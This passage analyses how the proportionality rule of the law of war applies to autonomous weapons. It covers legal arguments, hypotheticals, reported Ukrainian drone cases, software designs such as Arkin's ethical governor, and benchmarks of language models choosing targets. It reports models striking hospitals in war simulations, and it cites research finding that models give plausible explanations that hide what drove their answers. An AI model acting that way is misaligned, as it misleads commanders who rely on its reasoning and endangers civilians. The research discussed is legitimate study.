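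Abdul Hanan, whose sons aged eight and twelve died in the strike, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights with the help of the Berlin human rights organisation ECCHR. He argued that Klein had not done enough to find out whether civilians were near the tankers. In February 2021 the court's 17 judges unanimously held that Germany had investigated the strike adequately. They did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

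Kunduz is an awkward case for anyone who thinks human understanding keeps civilians safe. Heller (2023) complains that critics compare machines with an idealised human, and Klein fell well short of that ideal. He was in a command centre with a video feed and a staff, not under fire, and he still got it wrong after asking the right question several times.

Software might have helped Klein. A program that tracked people on the video could have shown that some arrived on foot from the villages and left in the same direction. If someone had asked even a general-purpose language model why dozens of people might gather around stranded fuel tankers at night, the answer would very likely have included that they wanted the fuel. That would not have established who they were, but it might have made Klein accept the low pass.

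### A platoon leader's account

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, draws the opposite lesson from his own mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in on his patrol. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

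Ramos accepts that software combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. But by his own account every input agreed, so a program using only those inputs would have found no contradiction. It would have needed other data, such as the positions of his own men. As at Kunduz, the commander took more confidence from the agreement between sources than he should have.

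Ramos still thinks that removing people from lethal decisions would be a mistake, at least in close combat on the ground. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intentions from context, while computers compare pixels with statistical patterns. He is less worried about autonomy at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer things a sensor could misidentify.

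His examples show convincingly that the task is hard, but they are weaker evidence that software cannot do it, because the child's safety depends on how often the soldier or the program gets the answer right, not on how either reaches it. Ramos's account of the battle does not help compare their accuracy, and it concerns identifying who was there rather than proportionality.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

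Neither Klein nor Ramos learned of his mistake in time to stop the attack. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The customary rule requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

How much is feasible depends on the weapon. A crew guiding a bomb by laser can sometimes steer it into an empty field if a child walks into view. Gunners cannot call back a shell, though they can stop before firing the next one. The duty does not outlaw shells, so it cannot by itself outlaw every weapon that nobody can stop after launch.

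Autonomous weapons make it unclear when an attack begins. If a weapon circles for hours before it finds a target, the attack could begin when someone activates it or when its sensors register the target. The ICRC favours activation, because that is the last time a human makes any assessment. It points out that a treaty on landmines similarly applies several of its rules from when soldiers lay the mine. On this reading, the duty to cancel the attack applies the whole time the weapon is searching.

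The words "becomes apparent" leave a possible loophole. If a weapon sends back no video, nothing may become apparent, and an army could avoid the duty by not looking. The ICRC tries to close the loophole by arguing that if the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that would let someone intervene before the strike, the rules on precautions may require using that one instead. It also holds that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions.

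### Judging at launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept nearly everything said so far about the limits of software and still deny that the weapons are unlawful. They reply that the commander judges proportionality when launching an autonomous weapon, as with any other weapon, so the weapon itself does not need to.

Rebecca Crootof, then a doctoral student in law at Yale, replied to Sebastian Wuschka in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). Wuschka had argued that using autonomous weapons must be unlawful because they cannot assess proportionality. Crootof agreed that they could not, but thought he had confused the weapon with the commander. An artillery shell cannot weigh civilian lives either, so people ask only whether the officer who ordered it fired did so properly.

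Crootof's main example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for and destroys enemy radars. The person who launches it knows that it will attack only radars that fit its programmed settings, within a certain area and for a limited time, but not which radar it will hit. Crootof argues that the commander may lawfully launch it if every attack it could make within those limits would be proportionate. She would generally rule out long-range unsupervised missions and missions in unknown territory.

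All weapons leave some gap between the decision and the harm. A shell may be in the air for half a minute and a cruise missile for over an hour, while a naval mine can wait for months. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes a parallel argument about telling soldiers from civilians. It maintains that the law mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. If an autonomous anti-tank weapon might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, whether anyone may use it depends on how many bulldozers are likely to be around, how important the tanks are and whether a more discriminating weapon is available.

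The article also relies on the Rendulic rule, which, like the reasonable commander standard, judges commanders on the information available to them. The rule takes its name from a German general who devastated part of northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. A tribunal acquitted him of that charge. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches a weapon over empty ground should not be guilty of a crime if someone unexpectedly walks onto it.

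This reply weakens the argument against autonomous weapons more than any prediction of better software does, because it doesn't depend on a machine ever judging well and it keeps a human commander in charge of the proportionality judgement. The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules than Crootof does, also holds that the user must assess every possible strike when activating the weapon. They disagree mainly about how often a commander can honestly make that assessment.

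### Six hours over empty ground

The reply is harder to defend in a hypothetical case. A commander wants to protect a group of transport aircraft from an enemy missile battery in the desert. The battery's radar is switched off. She launches a weapon that will circle over the area for six hours and dive on the radar if it starts transmitting. Surveillance shows nobody nearby except the radar's crew. Destroying the radar could save several aircraft, and the expected civilian harm is close to zero, so the attack is clearly proportionate.

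At hour three the aircraft leave. The radar is still a lawful target, because the enemy could use it another day, but destroying it now gains much less. A target's value often changes with the plan like this. At hour four, families who have fled a nearby town camp beside the radar, perhaps because its crew has water. Half an hour later the crew switches the radar on, and the weapon dives and kills the crew and twenty of the civilians.

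The weapon identified the radar correctly and hit it, so it would pass a test of accuracy. The commander's judgement was also sound when she made it, but by the time of the strike both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage had changed.

A defender of the weapon could say that she planned badly. She knew when the aircraft would leave, so she should have set the weapon to stop after three hours, and then nobody in the camp would have died. This is a good answer, and it fits the advice in Deveraux (2026), a US Army War College monograph, that the Pentagon should define appropriate human judgement for the whole process and not fixate on what an operator can do after activation. Many judgements that seem to expire were probably too broad to begin with.

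But even if the aircraft had needed protection for all six hours, the commander could have allowed for the chance that civilians would arrive. If she put it at 5 per cent in each hour, the chance that a group would be there by the end of hour six is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. With twenty likely deaths if a group was there, the expected harm of a strike at that point is about five deaths. She might reasonably think this acceptable to protect several aircraft. On this view, her judgement remains valid when the families arrive, because it already allowed for that possibility.

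This works as a defence of the commander but less well as an account of the strike, because five deaths is an average over cases in which nobody comes and cases in which twenty people die. Once the families are there, the expected harm is twenty deaths. If an officer sees them on a video feed, Article 57(2)(b) requires a new comparison using that figure. If nobody is watching, the weapon carries out a strike that the commander might have cancelled. That can happen while a bomb falls for 30 seconds, but six hours leaves far more time for it.

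### Limits on time, area, targets and strikes

The ICRC's answer is to limit what the weapon can do to what a commander can realistically judge in advance. It proposes limits on the duration and area of use, the types of target and the number of strikes, and would require that a person be able to intervene. It would also allow the weapon to be used only where no civilians are present.

Widening the area of an attack raises the risk to civilians in much the same way as extending its duration. Suppose the weapon may attack radars at several sites, with the same 5 per cent chance per hour that civilians will arrive at each one. The table shows the chance that they have arrived at at least one site.

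| | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 4 sites | 19% | 46% | 71% |

Going from one site to four increases the risk about as much as waiting four times as long. A commander who needs a large area can therefore compensate with a shorter period. The table assumes that arrivals at different sites are independent, but if an offensive empties a town, people may reach all four sites on the same afternoon. The table would then overstate the chance that any site has civilians and understate the chance that several groups are in danger at once.

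Armed forces already accept some limits of this kind. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires the weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or seek further instructions. A 1907 treaty on naval mines required certain mines to become harmless when the user loses control of them.

A limit on target types would not have protected the families. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and the radar was such an object throughout. This limit mainly protects civilians from being mistaken for targets, and does much less for those near a real target.

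Limiting the number of strikes caps the total harm and forces the commander to judge again before launching another weapon, but it does not make any single strike more likely to be proportionate. The Convention on Cluster Munitions uses a similar limit. To fall outside its ban, a munition must, among other things, contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and attack a single object.

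Confining the weapons to places without civilians would help most. The desert met this condition at launch but stopped meeting it at hour four. To keep civilians out for the whole period, the commander would need a fence, a patrol or a location that people cannot easily walk to. Autonomous weapons are therefore much easier to justify at sea than near a town.

The last safeguard is a person who can call off the strike. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted by the Mitchell Institute (2024), counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so an autonomous weapon can still be supervised. But in the desert, the ability to cancel would not be enough, because the operator might know only that the weapon was working normally. Someone would also have to be watching the radar site, know that the aircraft had left, and have time to act.

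The radio link is also vulnerable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, notes that once an enemy jams a drone, it has only the instructions given before launch to follow. Designers could make the weapon disarm itself whenever it loses its link, but armies often want autonomy so that drones can keep attacking through jamming. That setting would best protect civilians, but it would remove much of the reason for buying the weapon. For weapons that nobody can supervise, the ICRC asks for a mechanism that destroys or disables them, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their purpose.

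Software could provide a further safeguard without judging proportionality. A camera on the weapon could look for people or tents within, say, 300 metres of the radar, and the weapon could abort the dive if it found any. The program would only check whether the commander's assumption that the area was empty still held, which is a much simpler task for software than a proportionality judgement. This check would sometimes prevent a lawful attack, it would miss people under a roof, and an enemy could exploit it by putting up tents. In the desert, though, it would probably have saved the families.

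### Ship air defence, Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

The guns that warships use against incoming missiles satisfy most of the proposed limits. They defend a small area around the ship and fire at objects that approach like missiles. According to the ICRC, the operators of such systems can cancel or suspend an attack.

A ship may leave its guns in automatic mode for hours, and the commander's judgement can stay valid throughout because the reason for firing is built into the description of the target. A missile flying towards the ship is dangerous even if the rest of the plan has changed, whereas a transmitting radar may not threaten anyone's aircraft. The judgement would be less secure near a busy port or airport, because a stray burst could hit a ferry or the system could mistake an airliner for a threat.

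Two cases from the war in Ukraine are much further from these limits, but the evidence about them is less certain. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone towards the station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the exact target. The drone failed to get past a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

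The deaths are well documented. The claim that software chose the target comes from Ukrainian officers and from experts who examined the wreckage. They found no antennas for remote control, and an unencrypted computer module held images of the terrain and code listing the objects to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that about half a dozen drones flew together without emitting any radio traffic. Nvidia confirmed that it made the photographed modules, but this does not establish how the drones used them. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting.

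If the reports are right, the immediate cause of the deaths was the drone hitting a wall on its way, not the software's choice of target. A human pilot might or might not have avoided the wall. The operators' judgement also had little time to go out of date. People had decided to attack a petrol station beside an apartment building, and harm to civilians was foreseeable when they launched the drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". But attackers seldom select the bystanders whom an ordinary bomb kills either, and the proportionality rule concerns the harm they should have expected. By that standard, the operators' decision looks very hard to defend unless the station had great military importance.

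Tom's Hardware reports that the city has since hung plastic sheeting at odd angles around its propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A commander's knowledge of the weapon can therefore become outdated, just as knowledge of the target can. Test results from before the sheeting went up would now give an outdated figure for the weapon's accuracy.

The other case is a test that Ukrainian forces reportedly carried out near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. *New Scientist* made it public on 10 June 2026, in an article listed by the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company. According to Glavcom's Ukrainian summary, *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten small drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes,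 then searched a chosen part of the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode. Nobody could see their video or stop them. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry.

No footage of the attack exists, and Kokhanovskyy was not there, according to Glavnoe's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware also dates autonomous killings by Ukrainian drones to 2024, in a passage about an interview with a former Ukrainian defence minister, but it is unclear whether this independently confirms the account. The report of the test is plausible, but it comes from someone with a commercial interest in the technology.

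| | Ship air defence | Zaporizhzhia | Bakhmut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Around the ship | A petrol station in a city | A chosen part of the front |
| Target | Incoming missiles | Objects such as propane tanks | Anything the drones found |
| Civilians nearby | Usually none | Yes | Not reported |
| Could a person intervene? | Yes | Apparently not | Reportedly not |
| Basis for the account | Established military practice | Wreckage and Ukrainian officials | A drone maker who was not present |

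Both drone attacks seem to have been much shorter than the six hours in the invented case, so a strict time limit might have permitted them. The test near Bakhmut also had a limited area and only ten drones, but it had no real limit on targets. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy telling *New Scientist* that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". To launch such a weapon lawfully, a commander would have to be confident that it would not attack a civilian, a wounded soldier or someone trying to surrender.

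Some civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in 2024, though none were reported in the search area. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test, because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He also said officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the ban.

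## Attempts to write the judgement into software

Software that could weigh civilian harm against military advantage at the moment of attack might have spared the families in the desert. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such software, but a well-known philosophical argument implies that all of them must fail.

### The codifiability argument

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. The blog essay *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reduces the first of their two objections to three lines.

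1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

This applies to proportionality only if deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" takes moral judgement. Few people would deny that it does, since the decision depends on how much lives matter.

Purves and his co-authors concentrate on the second premise. They rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all.

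A rule about hospitals illustrates McDowell's point. A programmer might start with "never attack within 300 metres of a hospital", then add an exception when the staff evacuate one of the hospitals. The programmer then learns that the patients are still outside waiting for buses, and that a rocket launcher in the car park is about to fire on a city. Each amendment is reasonable, but there is no obvious point at which the programmer can stop adding them.

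The three philosophers defend the first premise much less. They treat it as a plain fact about robots, which follow step-by-step instructions written by people. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that such instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. They don't commit to what moral judgement requires instead. It might be consciousness or practical wisdom, for example, but they think a programmed machine could have neither. If they are right, their claim holds for "future iterations of AI into perpetuity".

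*Should we stop killer robots* replies that they overlook machine learning. A programmer can give a computer a method for finding patterns in sample cases and let it work out its own principles, without stating any moral rules.

This reply shows that "codifiable" is ambiguous. If it means that people can write the rules down in a form they understand, the second premise is plausible but the first is false, because software recognises faces even though nobody can write down the rules for doing so. If it means only that some finite program would give the right answers, the first premise is nearly trivial, because every computer runs a finite program. But McDowell's observation about written codes then does not establish the second premise, because a network of billions of learned numbers is also finite and is nothing like a code of conduct.

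A defender of human commanders could answer that there is no pattern to learn, because right actions have nothing in common that can be described without moral words. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged this view in 2000. They argued that children learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be a mystery if the cases had nothing in common. The defender might reply that children can do this because they share human fears and attachments. That could well be true, but it is much harder to be certain that every future machine would need those fears and attachments to learn the same thing.

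Even where rules exist, they can be hard to apply. Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following the laws of war is far more demanding than it looks, because the rules are of different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about a situation as a whole. Schieman presents these difficulties as an ambitious research agenda, not as proof that machines will fail.

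Most proposed software doesn't depend on winning this argument, because its designers get the moral judgement from elsewhere.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thinks machines might behave better than angry soldiers, designed the best-known attempt to write the proportionality judgement into software, with funding from the US Army. He described it in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and called it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the controls that carry them out, and can block an attack at the last moment.

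1. The robot's other software proposes an attack, and the governor receives sensor readings and information about the mission.
2. The governor checks the attack against a list of prohibitions. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It checks whether the robot's orders actually call for attacking this target. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for options that would probably destroy the target, and estimates the civilian harm from each.
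5. It selects the option with the least harm, provided that the harm is acceptable given the target's military importance. If no option qualifies, it blocks the attack.

According to Just Security, the constraints come from the law of war, including the principle of proportionality, and from the rules of engagement.

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation that drew on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces watched a large group of Taliban fighters gather in a cemetery and decided not to attack. The simulated governor also held fire, which was sensible, but it reached that result at the second step. It applied a flat prohibition on attacking a cemetery and never compared the fighters' importance with any civilian harm.

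The fourth step is Sharkey's "easy" problem, and computers are good at it. His "hard" problem lies in the word "acceptable" in the fifth step. Suppose the least harmful way to destroy a rocket launcher would probably kill three civilians. The robot fires if officials have entered 5 as the acceptable number for a target of that importance, but with the same sensors and program it holds fire if they have entered 2. People supply the value judgement as a number before the mission, and they also have to rate the target's importance.

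The codifiability argument is a weak objection to a device like the governor, since nobody needs to believe that it exercises moral judgement. It works more like a safety catch, and adding one to a robot that is already going to fight can only reduce the number of attacks the robot makes. The danger is that an army might trust the governor so much that it sends robots to places where it would otherwise have sent none.

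Another of Arkin's components raises a variable that he called "guilt" whenever an attack does more harm than the governor predicted. Once the variable is high enough, the robot can no longer use its more destructive weapons. This is a good idea in principle, but somebody has to set the threshold, and the robot has to find out whom it killed, which armies have found difficult even with months to investigate. Communications of the ACM also mentions a "responsibility advisor", meant to make operators understand what they are authorising and accept responsibility for it, so Arkin's own design keeps people involved.

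### Cautious limits set in advance

In 2013 the law professor Michael Schmitt and the army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher defended the legality of autonomous weapons in "Out of the Loop". They doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage well on their own, so they suggested that people could set the maximum acceptable civilian harm for each type of target beforehand, keep the figure low, and change it as the campaign developed.

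A low limit on civilian deaths prevents many excessive attacks but also some lawful ones. In an invented example, a weapon has 100 opportunities to attack a tank. In 20 of them, the tank has broken down far from the fighting, and any civilian death would be excessive. In 60, it is an ordinary tank, and destroying it would justify up to two civilian deaths. In the other 20, it is leading a breakthrough, and destroying it would justify up to five. In each group, half the attacks would kill no civilians, a fifth would kill one, a fifth would kill four and a tenth would kill eight. The weapon can identify a tank and estimate deaths perfectly, but it cannot distinguish between the three situations.

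| Limit for any tank | Attacks made | Disproportionate attacks made | Proportionate attacks forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 death | 70 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 deaths | 90 | 20 | 0 |

Only the limit of zero avoids every disproportionate attack, but it also rules out 20 of the 70 proportionate ones. Even with a limit of one, the weapon still kills civilians to destroy four broken-down tanks. The exact figures don't matter, because the same problem will arise whenever the value of a target varies and the weapon can't detect the difference.

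If a headquarters told the weapon which situation it was in, the limits could be 0, 2 and 5, and both kinds of error would disappear. People would then supply the missing judgement twice, by choosing the three limits and by deciding which one applied. This is close to what Schmitt and Thurnher meant when they said people should adjust the figures.

A very cautious limit can harm civilians as well as the army, because a tank that the weapon does not attack may shell a village the next morning. An enemy who works out that the limit is zero can also protect every tank by parking it next to a house. Still, an army that wants to use these weapons has little reason to object that caution makes them less useful, and caution would prevent few attacks on targets that are usually far from civilians.

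Cautious limits can also apply to identifying targets. Vestner gives the example of requiring 80 per cent certainty, before attacking, that an apparent civilian is not one. If the software's estimates are accurate, one in five people who only just meet this threshold is a civilian. Deciding whether that is tolerable is a moral choice, and an army that set the figure at 95 per cent would be making a different one with the same software.

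### Winter's calculation in lives

These limits leave the comparison of lives with military advantage entirely to people. Winter tries to make this comparison calculable by a machine. He adopts Newton and May's suggestion that planners should, where feasible, express military advantage as lives saved, so that both sides have the same unit. He then uses Bentham's list of seven features that determine the size of a pleasure or pain, including its intensity, duration and certainty, and the number of people it affects. An autonomous weapon would score gains and harms on these features, add up the scores and attack only if the gains were larger.

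In a hypothetical case, a strike on an artillery battery would probably kill four civilians, and the battery would probably kill six soldiers and three other civilians if it survived. If every life counts the same, the nine lives saved outweigh the four lost. But perhaps soldiers' lives should count for less, because soldiers accept risks that civilians do not. If each soldier counts as a fraction *s* of a civilian, the gain is 6*s* + 3, which is less than 4 when *s* is below 1/6. A general and a human rights lawyer could agree on every forecast and still disagree about *s*. Winter's common unit removes the need for *w*, the rate between harm and advantage, but it requires a value for *s* instead.

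Counting "lives saved" also requires an alternative to compare the strike with. An army could save most of its soldiers' lives by withdrawing, so presumably planners should compare the strike with another way of continuing the operation. The total will depend on which alternative they choose. For some targets the count is very indirect. Destroying a bridge might delay a column by two days, which might save hundreds of lives if the delay decides a battle and none if it doesn't.

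Winter wants planners to count both the advantage and the harm of a whole operation, including long-term damage to civilians' physical and mental health, and he calls states' reluctance to count harm this broadly "perverse". But widening the scope makes both forecasts less certain, so the machine would be subtracting one rough estimate from another.

Winter says people would set the values, because he thinks machines will be incapable of it for decades. Policy makers, lawyers, ethicists and officers would do it together before the weapon went into use. He points out that governments already put figures on life. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.6 million. The comparison is limited, because the department uses its figure to decide how much to spend on protecting people, while the weapon would use one to calculate how many people it may kill.

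The best part of the proposal is Winter's hope that states would publish the values they use, as they sometimes do with rules of engagement, and perhaps negotiate them with other states, or even with the enemy at the outbreak of a war. They might agree to give civilian harm more weight than they do now. When experienced officers differ as widely as they did in the experiment, a figure that a government has to defend in public could easily be fairer than the judgement of whichever officer is on duty. But this is an argument for public standards, which human commanders could follow too.

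Winter notes that Bentham did not expect anyone to apply his method with mathematical precision to every judgement, but says that technology has now made this possible. Computers can do the sums quickly, but they haven't supplied the values that go into them.

### Formal models of the rule

In 2022, Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik, Tom van Engers and their co-authors published a more precise version of the same idea, a computational model of the proportionality rule for military decision-support systems. As Vestner describes it, the harm side covers loss of civilian life, physical and mental injury, and damage to civilian objects. The advantage side includes gaining ground, disrupting the enemy's activities, diverting its forces, preserving one's own and lowering enemy morale. The model gives each value a numerical weight for its importance and also uses probabilities.

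A much simplified calculation of this kind, with invented numbers, might look like this.

| | Weight | Size of effect | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting enemy activities | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Preserving own forces | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Loss of civilian life | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Damage to civilian objects | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The advantage comes to 4.0 and the harm to 3.5, so the program approves the attack. If the weight on civilian life rises from 20 to 25, the harm becomes 4.25 and the program rejects it.

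People make value judgements when they set the weights and, less obviously, when they decide what belongs on the list and choose the final test. Lawyers could dispute, for example, whether lower morale is a "concrete and direct" advantage. In Vestner's account, the model compares the two levels directly and treats harm that outweighs the advantage as "excessive", so its designers have taken a position on a question that the treaty's wording leaves open.

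The great practical merit of such a model is that anyone can see why it gave its answer. A legal adviser who disagrees with the approval in the example can point to the 20 and ask who chose it, which nobody can do with a general's intuition. A staff officer who wants to know which assumption matters most may find this transparency more useful than the verdict.

Vestner expects that using software will gradually make the law more objective, because armies will have to define their terms. That could happen if many states published similar numbers and accepted them as legally binding. States have so far been reluctant, and Vestner quotes the July 2023 US law of war manual, which holds that assessing excessive harm "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis". Armies may also prefer to keep their numbers secret, as the Pentagon does with its current instruction on estimating collateral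 damage. An army could use secret numbers to guide its own decisions, but other states couldn't use them to clarify what "excessive" means.

### Systems that learn from examples

Winter assumed in 2018 that machines would for decades be limited to applying clearly defined rules. Language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, are not limited in this way. Anyone can describe a strike to one in ordinary English and get a legal opinion within seconds, even though no programmer has written a rule for the case. The objection that programmers can't foresee every situation is therefore much weaker than it was. The good reasons for caution that remain have more to do with evidence than with what is possible in principle.

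The experiment with officers and academics found no agreed answers that engineers could use to train or test a system. Engineers could train it to imitate officers, but imitating American officers would probably make it more permissive than imitating Israeli ones. A reported accuracy of 90 per cent would then mean only that the system usually agreed with the people the engineers had picked.

Some tests of a program's proportionality judgements don't require agreement on the right answer to every case. If the program judges an attack excessive with 10 expected civilian deaths, it should also judge it excessive with 20 when everything else is the same. The nationality of the civilians should make no difference. The program should always reject plainly excessive attacks. Engineers can run thousands of such checks, and a program that failed them would be unfit for use. A program that passed would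 be consistent, which no one has shown commanders to be, but it could still be consistently too permissive.

Learned systems also tend to do worse on cases that differ from their training data. Wars supply few examples, and those change quickly. Records of drone strikes on small groups of insurgents would be poor preparation for a war between two large armies fighting over ports. Most of the records would also concern attacks that somebody approved, so they would include few cases in which a careful officer said no. People struggle in unfamiliar situations too, but a staff officer will often notice that a situation is new and say so. A program may report the same level of confidence as usual unless its designers have found a way to prevent that.

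The wording of a question can affect a language model's answer more than it should. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changes in a question's format, such as spacing and punctuation, could shift one model's accuracy on a task by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models may be much less sensitive to format. In targeting, the differences in wording would be larger and more natural. Two analysts watching the same video might write "eight people, probably civilians" and "eight people not confirmed as fighters". Human experts are not immune either, as the order of the scenarios seems to have affected the academics in the experiment.

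It is also hard to know whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. A model's memo to a commander could likewise argue well about military advantage when its recommendation depended on an irrelevant detail of the file.

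People also invent reasons after the fact, and an investigator can't rerun an officer's decision with one fact changed to see whether he would decide differently. An investigator can do this a thousand times with a model, which would reveal a good deal about what drives its answers, provided that the army had kept a copy of the exact model and inputs.

### Language models in simulated wars

The benchmark in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) gives some idea of how language models choose targets when nobody stops them. It ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each model's 30 were split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In every simulation, the same model played six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30.

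Half of the actions on the list were strikes on physical targets. Five of these targets were military, five were "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power station, and five were civilian, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value by averaging the deaths in three real attacks from the past ten years. The values were 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

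| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

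LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than the other two models to strike at least one civilian target. The only statistically significant difference in the number of such strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the models did not differ reliably on dual-use targets. The region made little difference. All three models chose more harmful targets as the crisis went on, which suggests that a system's early recommendations may not reliably predict its later ones.

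Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation. A program that picked at random would strike a civilian target about 42 times, because such strikes made up a sixth of the listed actions. All three models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time. Choosing to bomb a hospital even once is still alarming, but how alarming depends partly on what people would have done in the same game, and Drinkall had no human players to compare the models with.

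The design may also have encouraged violence by offering 15 strikes among 30 actions, as Drinkall acknowledges in calling for tests with different prompts. Models that an army had adapted for its own use could behave differently, although Drinkall thinks it plausible that the same tendencies would persist. The American company Scale AI has already adapted Meta's Llama 3 for military planning.

The benchmark mostly measures distinction. A strike on a refugee camp is unlawful whatever its military advantage, so judging it requires no weighing of harm against advantage. The casualty values are closer to proportionality, but they cover only one side of the comparison. A model that attacked a railway station received a score of 30 whether the station was full of ammunition trains or commuters. Another approach, which Drinkall attributes to Mavi and colleagues (2025), is to order a model to carry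 out an unlawful attack and see whether it refuses. That also tests whether a model recognises clear violations. To test proportionality, researchers would have to vary the military advantage and the civilian harm separately and see whether the answers changed in the right direction.

These results also do not show what current models can do, because GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 date from 2024 and much more capable systems have since appeared. A newer model might never choose the hospital, but it might also be better at constructing a persuasive case for the railway station. Greater capability could therefore help or hurt, and an army can only find out by testing the particular model it intends to use.

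### A simulated officer and a simulated assistant

Many armed forces would rather have software help an officer than replace one. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled an officer and software assessing proportionality together. In their scenario, planners want to use a software flaw to disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour so that aircraft can get through. The city's military and civilian services share infrastructure, so the attack could also cut off hospital data links and the systems that control shipping.

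The model consists of equations describing how six quantities change over time, among them the officer's expertise, the assistant's competence, the officer's trust in the assistant and the amount of authority the assistant has. Most of them run from 0 to 1 or so. At the start, expertise is 0.50, competence 0.40, trust 0.40, shared understanding of the situation 0.25 and the assistant's authority 0.20. The uncertainty of the surroundings is 0.35. The assistant's authority changes at this rate:

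0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

With the starting values, this is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the officer at first hands more authority to the assistant. For about the first half hour, the two learn from each other and the proportionality score is slightly positive. Then trust collapses, the assistant loses its authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44 per cent of the time. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the plan fails the legal test and that the team should delay, abandon or replan the attack.

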